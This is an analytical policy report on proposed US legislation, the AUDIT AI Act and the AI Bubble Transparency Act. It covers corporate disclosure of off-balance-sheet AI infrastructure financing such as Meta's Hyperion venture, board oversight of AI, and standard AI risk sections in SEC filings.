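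Congress had required companies to disclose arrangements that "may" have a material effect. The SEC first proposed requiring disclosure unless the chance of such an effect was remote. Companies objected that this would overwhelm investors with information about unlikely events. In its final rules of January 2003, within six months of the law's passage, the SEC narrowed the requirement to arrangements "reasonably likely" to have a material effect. Under the proposal, a company would probably have had to disclose a guarantee with a one-in-ten chance of costing it billions, but it could easily have left that guarantee out under the final rules.

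Even so, the final rules were fairly demanding. They covered guarantees, interests a company kept in assets it had transferred to another entity, certain derivatives on its own shares, and obligations arising from VIEs that financed the company or leased things to it. Under a separate heading, management had to explain the business purpose of these arrangements, the amounts involved and anything likely to end them. All but the smallest companies also had to publish a table of contractual obligations showing when payments on debt, leases and purchase commitments were due.

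The effect of the disclosure rules is hard to separate from that of two accounting standards that companies had to adapt to at about the same time. FASB issued its new standard on guarantees in November 2002 and its first VIE standard in January 2003.

SEC staff examined the filings of 200 companies for a study that Congress had ordered in the same act. In 2005 they estimated that American public companies owed about $1.25 trillion in future rent that did not appear on their balance sheets. The staff based the estimate on figures that companies already disclosed in the notes to their financial statements, but still recommended changing the accounting. FASB issued a new lease standard in 2016, and public companies began using it in 2019. The standard requires Meta to record a liability when its Hyperion leases begin.

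The 2003 disclosure rules worked badly in the financial crisis because they were built around companies' obligations. Citigroup had set up investment vehicles that borrowed for short periods to buy long-term assets. When the vehicles' lenders withdrew in 2007, Citigroup took $49 billion of their assets onto its own balance sheet to protect its reputation, although its contracts did not require it to. The rules had given investors little warning of this. In December 2007, SEC staff wrote to companies with such vehicles, asking them to consider saying more about what the vehicles owned, how they borrowed and what support they might need. The AUDIT AI Act would base disclosure on the entities themselves, so a company might have to name a venture even if it owed the venture nothing. That is an improvement on the 2003 rules, although the bill leaves out banks such as Citigroup.

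Academic research gives some support to both disclosure and accounting reform. Bratten, Choudhary and Schipper (2013), in *Evidence that Market Participants Assess Recognized and Disclosed Items Similarly when Reliability Is Not an Issue*, found that investors and lenders treated leases disclosed only in the notes like those on the balance sheet when the figures in the notes were reliable. Callahan, Smith and Spencer (2012), in *An Examination of the Cost of Capital Implications of FIN 46*, found that FASB's VIE standard raised the cost of capital for the companies it affected. One explanation is that investors had been underestimating those companies' debts. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because rent is easy to work out from a lease, while a company's potential losses through a VIE are much less certain. They suggest that disclosure works when it contains usable numbers, and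 the AUDIT AI Act would leave that part to the SEC.

In November 2020 the SEC stopped requiring the separate heading and the table. It reasoned that they largely repeated the notes to the accounts and that many companies were referring readers from one to the other. Companies still have to discuss material obligations to unconsolidated entities and material cash requirements, but they can do it wherever it fits and in any form, and some kept the table.

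A few years later, technology companies began signing leases and purchase contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which a standard table would have made easy to compare. In April 2026, Morgan Stanley estimated that the largest cloud companies had announced more than $1 trillion in commitments, most of it not on their balance sheets, according to Iacone. Investors could still find much of this information in the filings, but one company's total might include contracts that another's left out.

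The SEC weakened its rules twice while Section 401(a) was in force, which also shows how much it can change without breaking the law. If Congress wants companies to publish a venture's debt every quarter, it would do better to require it in the AUDIT AI Act than to list debt among the details the SEC may consider.

### The provision applied to Hyperion

Meta's joint venture with Blue Owl shows what the bill would add for a company that already discloses a lot. The table compares the items that Faisal and IANS mention with what investors could learn by spring 2026 from Meta's first-quarter report, its announcement of the deal and press coverage.

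| Item | What investors could already learn | Status under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Joint venture, and its status as a VIE | Meta describes the venture and explains why it does not consolidate it | Already public |
| Entity that sold the bonds | Press reports describe the sale | Newly required, if the rules cover entities on the partner's side |
| Leases | Start in 2029, four-year initial term, $12.31 billion committed | Already public |
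| Guarantee | First 16 years of operation, threshold of about $28 billion | Already public |
| Servicing commitments | Meta manages construction and the property | Already public in outline |
| Ownership stakes | Meta 20%, Blue Owl funds 80% | Already public, but the SEC would decide whether to require it |
| Debt | $27.3 billion, according to the press | Left to the SEC |
| Major counterparties | Meta named Blue Owl, and the press named PIMCO | Left to the SEC |
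| Contractual commitments | Maximum possible loss of $45.99 billion | Already public, but the SEC would decide how much detail to require |

Most of the facts are already public, and the most useful new disclosure would be the amount of debt. Comparing it with the guarantee would show how much of the borrowing Meta backs. Readers can't work this out from Meta's figure for its maximum loss, because that figure also includes rent and future contributions.

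The SEC would have to decide whether Meta must report the entity that sold the bonds, which belongs to Blue Owl's side of the deal. If a company has to name only the entities it partly owns, its partners could do all the borrowing one level up, and the rule would not cover the debt. The 2003 rules dealt with a similar problem by covering what a company had promised as well as what it owned. A rule that covered any entity whose debts depend on the company's rent or guarantee would apply to the Hyperion bonds.

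The bill would reveal more about projects that companies have disclosed little about. For example, Meta described its partner in the data-centre project it approved in March 2026 only as a third party. Meta is under no pressure to say more, because its contribution is small for a company of its size. The AUDIT AI Act would require it to identify the venture once the parties had created it, but the SEC would decide whether Meta also had to name the partner.

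### Companies the provision would miss

Blue Owl is listed in New York, but as an investment firm it would presumably count as a financial company and have nothing to report under this provision. The same goes for Apollo, Blackstone, the insurers that buy data-centre bonds and the banks that lend to the ventures. Excluding them makes some sense, because a bank may have thousands of loans with some connection to AI and already answers to other regulators. But an insurer's shareholders have as much interest in knowing its exposure to data centres as Meta's shareholders have in knowing Meta's.

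It is less clear which companies should count as financial and so be exempt. Equinix and Digital Realty are two of the world's largest data centre owners, and Equinix builds its biggest sites through joint ventures with investors such as Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC. Both companies are real estate investment trusts, which the SEC's industry codes group with finance, insurance and real estate. If the SEC used those codes to decide which companies are financial, both would be exempt. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a company counts as financial if it gets at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities or has at least 85% of its assets in them. Renting out data centres probably wouldn't qualify, so both companies would have to report. The Dodd-Frank test would suit the bill much better, because the bill is about the kind of business these companies do.

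The provision does not cover private companies. Anthropic, now public, would have to comply, and so would Broadcom, which supports the vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic. Investors might then be able to read both companies' disclosures about that deal. OpenAI would be covered only if it were a reporting company when the rules took effect. While an AI developer stays private, outsiders mostly learn about its commitments from its public partners. In January 2026, for example, Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts. Investors could see from this how much Microsoft depended on OpenAI, but they learned very little about how OpenAI would find the money.

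It is also unclear whether the bill would cover foreign companies. Many of those with shares listed in the United States file a different annual report, Form 20-F, and no 10-Q. Neither Faisal nor IANS mentions these companies. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and one of OpenAI's main backers, is listed in Tokyo and does not report to the SEC.

The provision might also miss part of the circular financing that worries Warner. When Nvidia buys shares in a customer, the purchase creates no joint venture, SPV or debt. Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity is easier to describe as a financing arrangement, because lenders rely on it. A company could therefore have to report the promise but not the shares, although the two together show how far the supplier is supporting its own sales. The SEC could close this gap by asking suppliers to report their investments in major customers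 alongside those customers' purchases.

### The view from the lenders' side

Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal's bill would start with the companies that the AUDIT AI Act leaves out. Warren first tried to get the information without legislation. In January 2026, she and other senators wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, asking him to investigate AI-related debt (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They used Meta's Hyperion venture as an example and argued that its structure "conceals the company's true financial condition" and lets Meta borrow more than it otherwise could. That claim is too strong, because Meta discloses a lot about the venture, but an investor who looked only at the balance sheet would get the wrong impression. According to the committee, the Treasury did not confirm that it would investigate.

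The senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), or S. 4743, on 10 June, according to the official record, a day before they announced it. The bill would require the director of the Office of Financial Research to order financial companies, within 180 days of enactment, to report their AI-related loans, bonds and shares. For each debt, they would have to list the borrower, amount, interest rate, term and collateral. Lenders would also report the borrower's revenue, profit and total debts, including those held off its balance sheet.

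The director could exempt small firms, including banks with less than $10 billion in assets and companies with less than $500 million of AI exposure. The director could also subpoena any firm that refused to report. Within a year of enactment, the chair of the Financial Stability Oversight Council would publish a report on how large and interconnected the exposures are and how a sharp fall in AI investments could threaten the financial system. The leaders of the Senate and House committees that oversee finance would receive the underlying data unredacted.

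The data would show how many of the Hyperion bonds each American insurer, bank or fund held and what interest it earned. Regulators could see whether the same insurer also held Oracle's bonds and a stake in a private credit fund that lent to CoreWeave. No public company's 10-K could show that, however detailed the SEC's rules were. The data would largely miss foreign investors, because the office's powers extend mainly to companies organised in the United States.

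The data might still omit Meta's guarantee, since a lender could list only the building as collateral. Regulators would need Meta's own filings to see the guarantee and its conditions.

The public could read every filing under the AUDIT AI Act, but only the council's report under the Warren bill. Companies would update their AUDIT AI Act filings every quarter, whereas S. 4743 requires one collection of data and sets no date for a second. If the office collected the data in early 2028, regulators would have a very good picture of that moment but might have nothing newer if a downturn came in 2030.

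Some of the lenders' data is already public. Mutual funds publish their holdings, and American insurers list the bonds they own in reports to state regulators, so a patient analyst can find many of the institutions that hold a particular data-centre bond. Loans from private credit funds and credit lines from banks are much harder to trace. The Warren bill would add the most information about this lending, and the IMF and the BIS watched these lenders most closely in 2026.

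### Duplication, secrecy and the meaning of "AI infrastructure"

Companies could fairly object that they would be publishing the same facts twice. The SEC accepted that argument in 2020, and it is largely true for a deal like Hyperion. The second version could be less reliable than the first, because auditors check the notes to the accounts but only read the rest of the annual report for inconsistencies. Shareholders could also sue a company that revised a number in one place and forgot to revise it in the other.

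A single table could answer most of this objection. It would list each entity with its debt, the company's stake and the most the company could lose, and refer to the audited notes for everything else. Meta already has nearly all of the numbers, so its costs would be small. If companies had to tag the figures in machine-readable form, as they already do in their financial statements, an analyst could add them up across the industry in minutes. The burden would be greater for a company with many small ventures, but its current disclosures are also the most likely to obscure something in a total.

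The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, takes the opposite view of the existing rules. Its *Require Full-Deal Transparency* calls on federal policymakers either to forbid public companies from using SPVs to keep data-centre investments off their balance sheets or to investigate the terms of the deals in full. A ban would leave investors with less to piece together, but it would also force companies to record debts they may have no duty to repay, including in ventures where outside investors actually carry the risk. Disclosure lets readers distinguish those ventures from ones like Hyperion, as long as the company has to publish its guarantees alongside the debt.

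Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some details than others. A company that reveals what it pays for power or chips weakens its position in the next negotiation. A rival that learns the size and opening date of a new site can work out how much computing the company expects to need. Naming a venture after the contracts are signed, or publishing its total debt, seems less likely to do damage. Rating agencies and investors in privately sold bonds already receive detailed terms before the sale, so the company's own shareholders may know less about the deal than its partner's lenders do.

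The SEC already requires companies to file their most important contracts as exhibits to their reports, but lets them black out passages that are not material and that they normally keep private. It could apply the same test here and let a company report its total debt while withholding the price it pays for electricity. Counterparties' names would be the most disputed item. Accounting rules require a company to report when one customer accounts for at least 10% of its revenue, but do not require it to name the customer, and Nvidia's filings have long referred to its largest customers by letters. A rule that required companies to name financing partners but not customers would be awkward in circular deals, where one company can be both.

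Defining "AI infrastructure" may be the hardest of the three problems. The same data centre can train a language model in the morning and process supermarket orders in the afternoon, and its owner may not know the proportions in advance. Power supply is even harder to classify. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner, Constellation, planned to restart. The contract helps Constellation justify the investment, and Microsoft wants the power for its data centres. It is unclear whether that makes the reactor AI infrastructure, and companies with good lawyers would argue for whichever answer suited them.

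Warren and Blumenthal list types of company rather than types of asset: chip makers, data centres, cloud providers, AI developers and data infrastructure. This is simpler for lenders, who know which company they lent to, but it is too broad, because an insurer that owned an Amazon bond would have to report it even if Amazon had spent the money on warehouses.

In its rule for the AUDIT AI Act, the SEC could drop the test of what the computers are used for and cover every data centre above a certain electrical capacity, together with the chips inside it and any power plant built mainly to supply it. Before signing a lease, companies know how many megawatts a site will draw. The rule would cover some data centres that do little AI work, but investors in those sites face much the same risks from long leases, guarantees and falling property values.

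## What companies would have to say about their oversight of AI

Under the AUDIT AI Act's second requirement, a company would have to disclose whether it has an AI governance policy and whether a board committee oversees its use of AI. If it lacks either, it would have to explain why. According to Faisal, a company with a policy would also have to publish it, though IANS does not mention this requirement.

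An AI governance policy typically sets out who may approve a new use of AI, what testing it needs first and who is responsible when something goes wrong. A board committee is a small group of directors who study one subject, such as the accounts or executives' pay, and report to the full board.

Faisal and IANS describe the committee requirement differently, probably because each covers half of it. Faisal describes a committee "dedicated exclusively to AI", while IANS reports that the bill's text lets a company name an existing committee with wider duties that already oversees AI. On that reading, a company would report whether it has a dedicated committee and, if not, could name another, such as its audit committee. IANS is the better guide here because it addresses the question directly and attributes the answer to the bill's text. No company would have to set up a new committee, but it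 is less clear whether naming an audit committee would meet the standard or only explain why the company fell short.

The financing provision exempts financial companies, but neither account mentions such an exemption for this provision or says that it applies only to heavy users of AI. A bank, or a restaurant chain that uses AI only to plan shifts, might therefore have to disclose how it oversees AI.

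Since 2010 the SEC has required companies to describe their board's role in overseeing risk, usually in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote at the annual meeting. The rule doesn't refer to AI, so a company can often comply without mentioning it.

### What companies disclose now

Many of the largest companies have started to disclose their oversight of AI voluntarily. The accounting firm EY reviews filings by the Fortune 100, the hundred American companies with the highest revenue, and its 2025 review covered 80 of them (Morrison, 2025, *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the share naming AI as a focus of board oversight rose from 16% to 48% in a year.

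Smaller companies say much less. Of the 3,048 American companies covered in ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), only 245 disclosed that their board oversees AI. ISS advises large investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings. ISS-Corporate, a related business that sells services to companies, has also published figures on AI policies.

| Companies | Year | What they disclosed | Share | Source |
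|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune 100 (80 companies) | 2025 | AI as a focus of board oversight | 48% | Cybersecurity Dive |
| Fortune 100 (80 companies) | 2025 | A board committee responsible for AI | 40% | Cybersecurity Dive |
| S&P 500 (large listed companies) | 2025 | Board oversight of AI | 22% | ISS-Corporate |
| S&P 500 | 2025 | AI policies or frameworks | 24% | ISS-Corporate |
| Russell 3000 (nearly all sizeable listed companies) | 2025 | AI policies or frameworks | 6% | ISS-Corporate |
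| Russell 3000 and S&P 500 (3,048 companies) | Published 2026 | Board oversight of AI | 8% | ISS |

These figures measure what companies disclose, and boards probably do more than that. EY's *2025 Q3 audit committee update* (2025) cites a survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors in which more than 62% of respondents said their board set aside time to discuss AI, up from 28% in 2023. Directors who answer such surveys may be more diligent than most, but that can't explain the whole gap between 62% and 8%. The bill's main effect in its first year would probably be to make companies describe arrangements they already have.

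Most companies that have assigned oversight of AI to a board committee have chosen the audit committee, according to EY. If the bill accepted only a committee devoted to AI, almost every company in the country would have to explain why it had none, and investors would learn very little from the explanations.

Investors seem to want this information. In a 2024 survey by Glass Lewis, another firm that advises on votes, 65% of American investors said companies should clearly disclose the board's role in overseeing AI, according to the Society for Corporate Governance (2026). Nearly half wanted companies to write that role into a committee's charter or a similar document, a step that neither account of the bill mentions.

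### How comply or explain works

This kind of rule, called "comply or explain", lets a company go without a practice if it says so and gives its reasons. Britain adopted the approach after a committee led by Adrian Cadbury published a code of good practice for boards in 1992. The code recommended, for example, that boards have at least three non-executive directors. The London Stock Exchange required companies to say whether they followed the code and to give reasons for any departure.

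Such a rule can change what companies do because writing a policy may be easier than explaining every year why there isn't one. Someone has to find out whether the company has a policy, and the directors have to approve the answer before it goes into a public filing. If the answer is no, investors can compare the company with rivals that said yes, and proxy advisers such as ISS can recommend that shareholders vote against its directors.

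Lawyers have their own reason to want a company to report that a board committee oversees AI. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. One reason was that the board had no committee for food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million in 2021. If AI were as central to a company as food safety is to an ice cream maker, a filing saying that no committee oversaw AI could become evidence against its directors.

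After the British code appeared, chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs when their companies did badly, according to *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover* (Dahya, McConnell and Travlos, 2002), which studied 460 industrial companies from 1989 to 1996. The change was concentrated in companies that had altered their boards to comply, which suggests that the new directors contributed to it. But those companies may have wanted stronger boards even without the code.

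Canada has a longer record. From the end of 2014, most provinces required listed companies to disclose whether they had a policy on finding women directors and targets for how many to have, and to explain if they did not. Regulators reviewed about 700 companies in 2015 and found that women held 11% of board seats, a share that rose to 27% by 2023. The Canadian rule probably caused only part of that increase. Women's share of S&P 500 board seats rose from 20% to 33% over the same period, and the US had no comparable national rule for most of that time. Canadian companies without targets commonly explained that they chose directors on merit, which could be true of any company and so doesn't help shareholders tell companies apart.

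Explanations like that are common. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) followed 245 non-financial British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the code rose, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations. A 2009 study for the European Commission examined 270 listed companies in 18 countries and found that explanations were inadequate in more than 60% of cases.

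The evidence suggests that "comply" works better than "explain". Companies tend to adopt the practice, and those that don't tend to give explanations of little use. The definition of the practice is therefore very important. The British code described what a good board looked like. Neither account of the AUDIT AI Act reports any minimum content for an AI governance policy, and a company could comply with a one-page instruction to staff to use AI responsibly.

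### The precedents in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress has used this method before, in two other sections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 406 made companies disclose whether they had a code of ethics for their senior financial officers and, if not, why not. Enron had a code, but its board had waived it so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with the company. The act therefore also required companies to promptly disclose any change to the code or any waiver of it for those officers.

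The SEC extended the rule to chief executives and defined a code of ethics as written standards reasonably designed to deter wrongdoing and to promote honest conduct, accurate disclosure, obedience to the law, internal reporting of violations and accountability. Companies also have to make the code public, for instance on their website.

Codes of ethics are now almost universal among large companies, but the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq made them compulsory in 2003, so it's impossible to know how many companies would have adopted one just to avoid explaining why they had none. *Commonality in Codes of Ethics* (Forster, Loughran and McDonald, 2009) compared codes from S&P 500 companies and a sample of smaller ones, and found many shared sentences and a few codes that were essentially identical. A company that copies a rival's code may still follow it, but it has probably not thought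 hard about its own risks.

Section 407 required companies to disclose whether their audit committee included a "financial expert", and to explain if it did not. The SEC first proposed a definition centred on people who had prepared or audited accounts. Companies objected that too few people would qualify, and the final rule also accepted people who had supervised such work, including many former chief executives.

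Investors seem to have cared about the difference. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) studied share prices around the appointment of 702 directors to audit committees between 1993 and 2002. Prices rose when the new director had accounting expertise, but did not react to directors who were experts only under the wider definition.

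Linck, Netter and Yang (2009) studied more than 8,000 companies and found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, new directors were more likely to be financial experts and committees met more often. Directors also became more expensive, particularly for small companies. The law changed so much at once that no one can attribute these effects to Section 407 alone, but the rise in costs is a good reason for the SEC to keep the AI requirement simple for smaller companies.

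### The SEC's cybersecurity rule

A closer model is the cybersecurity rule that the SEC adopted in July 2023, which Strauss and colleagues drew on for their proposal to bring AI governance into SEC reporting. Companies must describe in their 10-K how the board oversees cybersecurity risk, name any committee responsible and say how that committee learns about the risk. They must also describe management's role. A company whose board does nothing doesn't have to explain why.

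In March 2022 the SEC had also proposed that companies name any director with cybersecurity expertise and describe that expertise. Many companies objected that too few such people existed and that boards would feel pressure to recruit a specialist at the expense of broader experience. The SEC dropped the item, reasoning that managers do most of the work on cybersecurity and that directors with general experience of risk can often supervise them well. It also dropped a proposed requirement to say how often the board discussed cybersecurity.

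The SEC also replaced "policies and procedures" with "processes", partly so that companies would not publish details useful to attackers. The new wording also meant that companies without a written policy did not have to disclose that they lacked one. The AUDIT AI Act would require companies to disclose that they have no written AI policy, and by Faisal's account it would require those with a policy to publish it. The SEC would need an exception for details that could help an attacker, such as how a company filters malicious instructions to its chatbot.

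Companies were already disclosing more about cybersecurity before the rule. Among the Fortune 100 companies that EY follows, the share that said they followed an outside cybersecurity framework rose from 4% in 2019 to 57% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, according to Lion Specialty's *How Fortune 100 companies are disclosing AI risk*. The share that reported rehearsing for an attack rose from 3% in 2019 to 58% in 2025. The rule requires neither disclosure, so pressure from investors and a run of serious attacks probably explain much of the growth.

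Directors' disclosed expertise followed a similar pattern, though without a requirement. The share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% in 2021 to 27% in 2025, while the share with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% to 2.7%, according to figures from the Conference Board, a business research group, in PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026).

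### Paper committees, scarce experts and cautious lawyers

The SEC's current leaders doubt that such disclosure is needed. In December 2025, the agency's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI. Chairman Paul Atkins replied that month that existing rules already require companies to report material information about AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Another commissioner said such a requirement "could nudge companies to set up a superfluous AI oversight function", as quoted by The D&O Diary.

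The commissioner is right about the pressure, and the evidence on "comply or explain" supports this. A restaurant chain that plans shifts with AI has little need for a committee, but might create one to avoid an awkward paragraph in its annual report. IANS's reading of the bill answers most of this objection, since the chain could name its audit committee. The chain could also explain briefly that it barely uses AI, which would be informative too.

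It's harder to stop a company that relies heavily on AI from having a committee in name only. Enron's audit committee was chaired by Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school, but it didn't protect shareholders. The SEC could make such a committee easier to spot by asking companies how often it discussed AI and which executive reported to it. That would make it harder for a company to hold no meetings at all, though it could still hold perfunctory ones each quarter.

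There is a shortage of qualified directors. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covered about 600 directors of American public companies, 71% said their board needed to strengthen its AI skills. The bill, as IANS and Faisal describe it, doesn't require experts, so companies could comply with the directors they have. Boards are partly responsible for the shortage. Only 27% of directors in the survey rated specialised expertise in fields such as AI as very important when choosing a new colleague, while 81% rated fit with the board's culture as very important.

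Asking companies to name their AI experts might not help much. The share of S&P 500 companies that credited at least one director with AI experience rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, according to *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). EY found that the experience Fortune 100 companies listed ranged from serving on the board of an AI company to completing a certificate in AI ethics. Without a definition of AI experience, a company could truthfully say that a director with either background has it.

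Publication has a different weakness, which is that lawyers know a vague policy is safer than a precise one. Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 2010 after the company concluded that he had broken its code of conduct, and shareholders sued, arguing that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2017 because the code expressed aspirations and did not promise that everyone would meet them. A company that says it "values responsible AI" has little to fear from such a lawsuit, but one that says it tests every model for bias before use could be liable if it skips a test. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's enforcement chief is looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, which gives lawyers another reason for caution.

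A company could also keep its real rules in an internal manual and publish a page of principles as its "policy". The SEC could limit this by listing the subjects a policy must cover, as it did for codes of ethics. California went further in 2025 with SB 53, which required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and allowed fines for those that broke their own framework. The fines make a published policy enforceable, but they also give companies a reason to promise less.

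A milder remedy could follow Section 406, which requires a company to tell the public within days when it excuses a senior officer from its code of ethics. The AUDIT AI Act could require the same when executives let a product go ahead without the tests required by the company's own AI policy. Shareholders would probably learn more from such a notice than from the policy itself, though neither IANS nor Faisal mentions this requirement.

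## The standard AI risk section in annual reports

The bill's third requirement for companies is the standard AI risk section that those with significant AI exposure would add to their 10-K. Faisal lists five subjects:

- dependence on other companies' foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built
- concentration among the companies that provide computing power
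- volatile costs of training and running models
- liabilities tied to data licensing
- reliance on foreign frontier models, meaning the most advanced models from abroad

IANS mentions the first four but not foreign models, perhaps only to save space.

Neither account specifies how much exposure counts as significant. A threshold based on spending would cover Microsoft and Meta but could leave out a small software company whose only product runs on someone else's model. Using the share of revenue that depends on AI would include the software company, but that share is hard to calculate once a company uses AI in most of its products. Neither account mentions an exemption for banks, so a bank that runs its fraud checks on an outside model might also have to write the section.

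Some companies face a threat from AI that others make or use, a risk that none of the five subjects clearly covers. Chegg, which sells homework help, lost almost half its market value in one day in May 2023 after saying that ChatGPT was hurting sign-ups. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) reports that Reddit's shareholders have sued the company, alleging that it played down the damage from Google's use of AI. It argues that companies should disclose the effects of AI used by competitors, customers and suppliers.

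The list also covers dependence on a few suppliers, but not on a few customers. For a cloud company, the greater danger may be that one AI developer stops paying. Microsoft depends on OpenAI in this way and might leave that risk out of the new section.

### How the five risks reach profits

A company that builds on another company's AI model has to pay more or rebuild its product if the developer raises prices, retires the model or withdraws access. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, which said it had less than five days' notice. Windsurf was a private company, but many listed software companies build on models from the same few developers.

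Computing power also comes from a small number of suppliers, and customers with few alternatives have to accept their prices. Amazon raised the price of reserved blocks of AI servers by about 15% in January 2026. A technical fault at a supplier can also disrupt its customers' businesses. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, people had trouble using Snapchat, Venmo and Robinhood for hours.

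A company pays to train a model before the model earns anything, and its running costs rise with every use. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to provide to one more user, so a popular AI feature can raise a software company's sales while lowering its profit margin. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that the gross margin of its cloud business had fallen to 67%, from 70% a year earlier, which it attributed to its investment in AI.

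A developer that trains a model on material it had no right to use may have to pay the owners. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated copies of about 500,000 books. The final wording may determine whether the section would cover such claims. IANS refers to "data rights", which would include them, but Faisal's "data licensing" could cover only contracts to buy or sell data.

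Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba, and praised it as fast and cheap. Companies can download many Chinese models and run them on their own servers, so the developer cannot switch them off. But the US government could restrict their use, or large customers could refuse to accept them, and a company using one would then have to pay for a more expensive model. A French model carries less of this risk, so investors would learn little from a disclosure that said only that a model was foreign.

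### The current rule on risk factors

Item 105 of Regulation S-K already requires a company to describe the material factors that make its shares or bonds a risky investment and to explain how each risk affects it. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any business, and a company that lists them must put them at the end under a separate heading. The smallest public companies can leave risk factors out of their 10-K, and it is unclear whether they would have to write the AI section.

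In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten risk factor sections by requiring a summary from any company whose section ran over 15 pages. Many companies kept the long version and added the summary, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins Highlights State Competition and Disclosure Reform* (2026).

Companies write so many general warnings mainly because of shareholder lawsuits. A 1995 law protects a company whose forecast turns out wrong if it published "meaningful cautionary statements" alongside the forecast. For example, a company might predict that its AI assistant will raise revenue by 20%, then miss the target because its model supplier doubles its prices. A court is much more likely to dismiss the lawsuit if the company had warned about the supplier's prices. Lawyers include every risk they can think of because a missing warning could cost the company millions and adding one takes almost no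 work. SEC Chairman Atkins called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", according to Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*.

A general warning can still expose a company to a lawsuit. Facebook warned investors that others might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over the warning because it presented something that had already happened as only a possibility. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without ruling on the question. A company that keeps warning that its model supplier "may" raise prices after the supplier has raised them could face a similar claim.

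### What companies say about AI

The Conference Board found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. They most often mentioned damage to their reputation, followed by cybersecurity. Neither is among the bill's five subjects, so the new section could add information even for companies that already discuss AI at length.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, but many of the passages were generic or contained little about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. According to Strauss and colleagues, SEC staff have noticed the same problem, and their letters to companies often ask for more detail about AI.

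Strauss and colleagues' own study of 8-Ks covered 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. They used GPT-5 nano, a small language model, to classify the tone of the 7,440 filings that had enough readable text. It labelled two-thirds of them positive, 18% negative and 15% neutral. Nearly all the filings dealt with business deals and financial matters, and few mentioned safety.

The largest technology companies, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, each made only 9 to 14 AI-related filings in almost three years. Because materiality depends on a company's size, a rule about single important events will produce few filings from the companies that matter most to the AI market. Strauss and colleagues conclude that these companies need a requirement in the 10-K.

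They also treat lawsuits as evidence that investors want better information. They cite 7 securities class actions over misleading statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025, and describe the rise as nearly exponential. Three counts are too few to support that description, and the partial count for 2025 is lower than the 2024 total. Shareholders also tend to sue when a share price falls, whether or not the disclosure was bad.

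The 10-K section that Strauss and colleagues propose would cover a company's reliance on outside model providers, important data sources or a single cloud company, which matches three of the bill's subjects. It would also explain how the company tests its AI systems, monitors them and responds when something goes wrong. The bill's five subjects concern costs and suppliers more than whether the products work.

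The bill would also move faster than Strauss and colleagues recommend. They want the SEC to start with guidance that explains, with examples, which AI risks are material. The SEC did this for cybersecurity, issuing guidance in 2011 and 2018 before its 2023 rule, and they believe companies adapted easily to that rule because they had prepared for years. The AUDIT AI Act would give the SEC 180 days to write a rule, without those years of preparation.

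### The advisory committee's proposal and the SEC's response

The SEC received similar advice a year before the bill from its Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 2010 to advise the agency on investors' behalf. The committee voted 14 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to recommend guidance on AI disclosure, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025).

Besides disclosure of board oversight, the committee wanted each company to define what it means by AI and report how it uses the technology. If the effects were material, the company would report separately on its internal operations and on consumer products. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives job cuts and retraining as examples of what a company might report about its operations. For consumer products, an airline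 might explain how AI influences its ticket prices. Companies would have up to a year to prepare.

In support, the committee cited figures showing that 60% of S&P 500 companies saw AI as a material risk but only 40% provided AI-related disclosures. The Conference Board's higher count suggests that the disclosure figure depends a lot on what researchers count as a disclosure, so the gap may not be evidence of widespread concealment.

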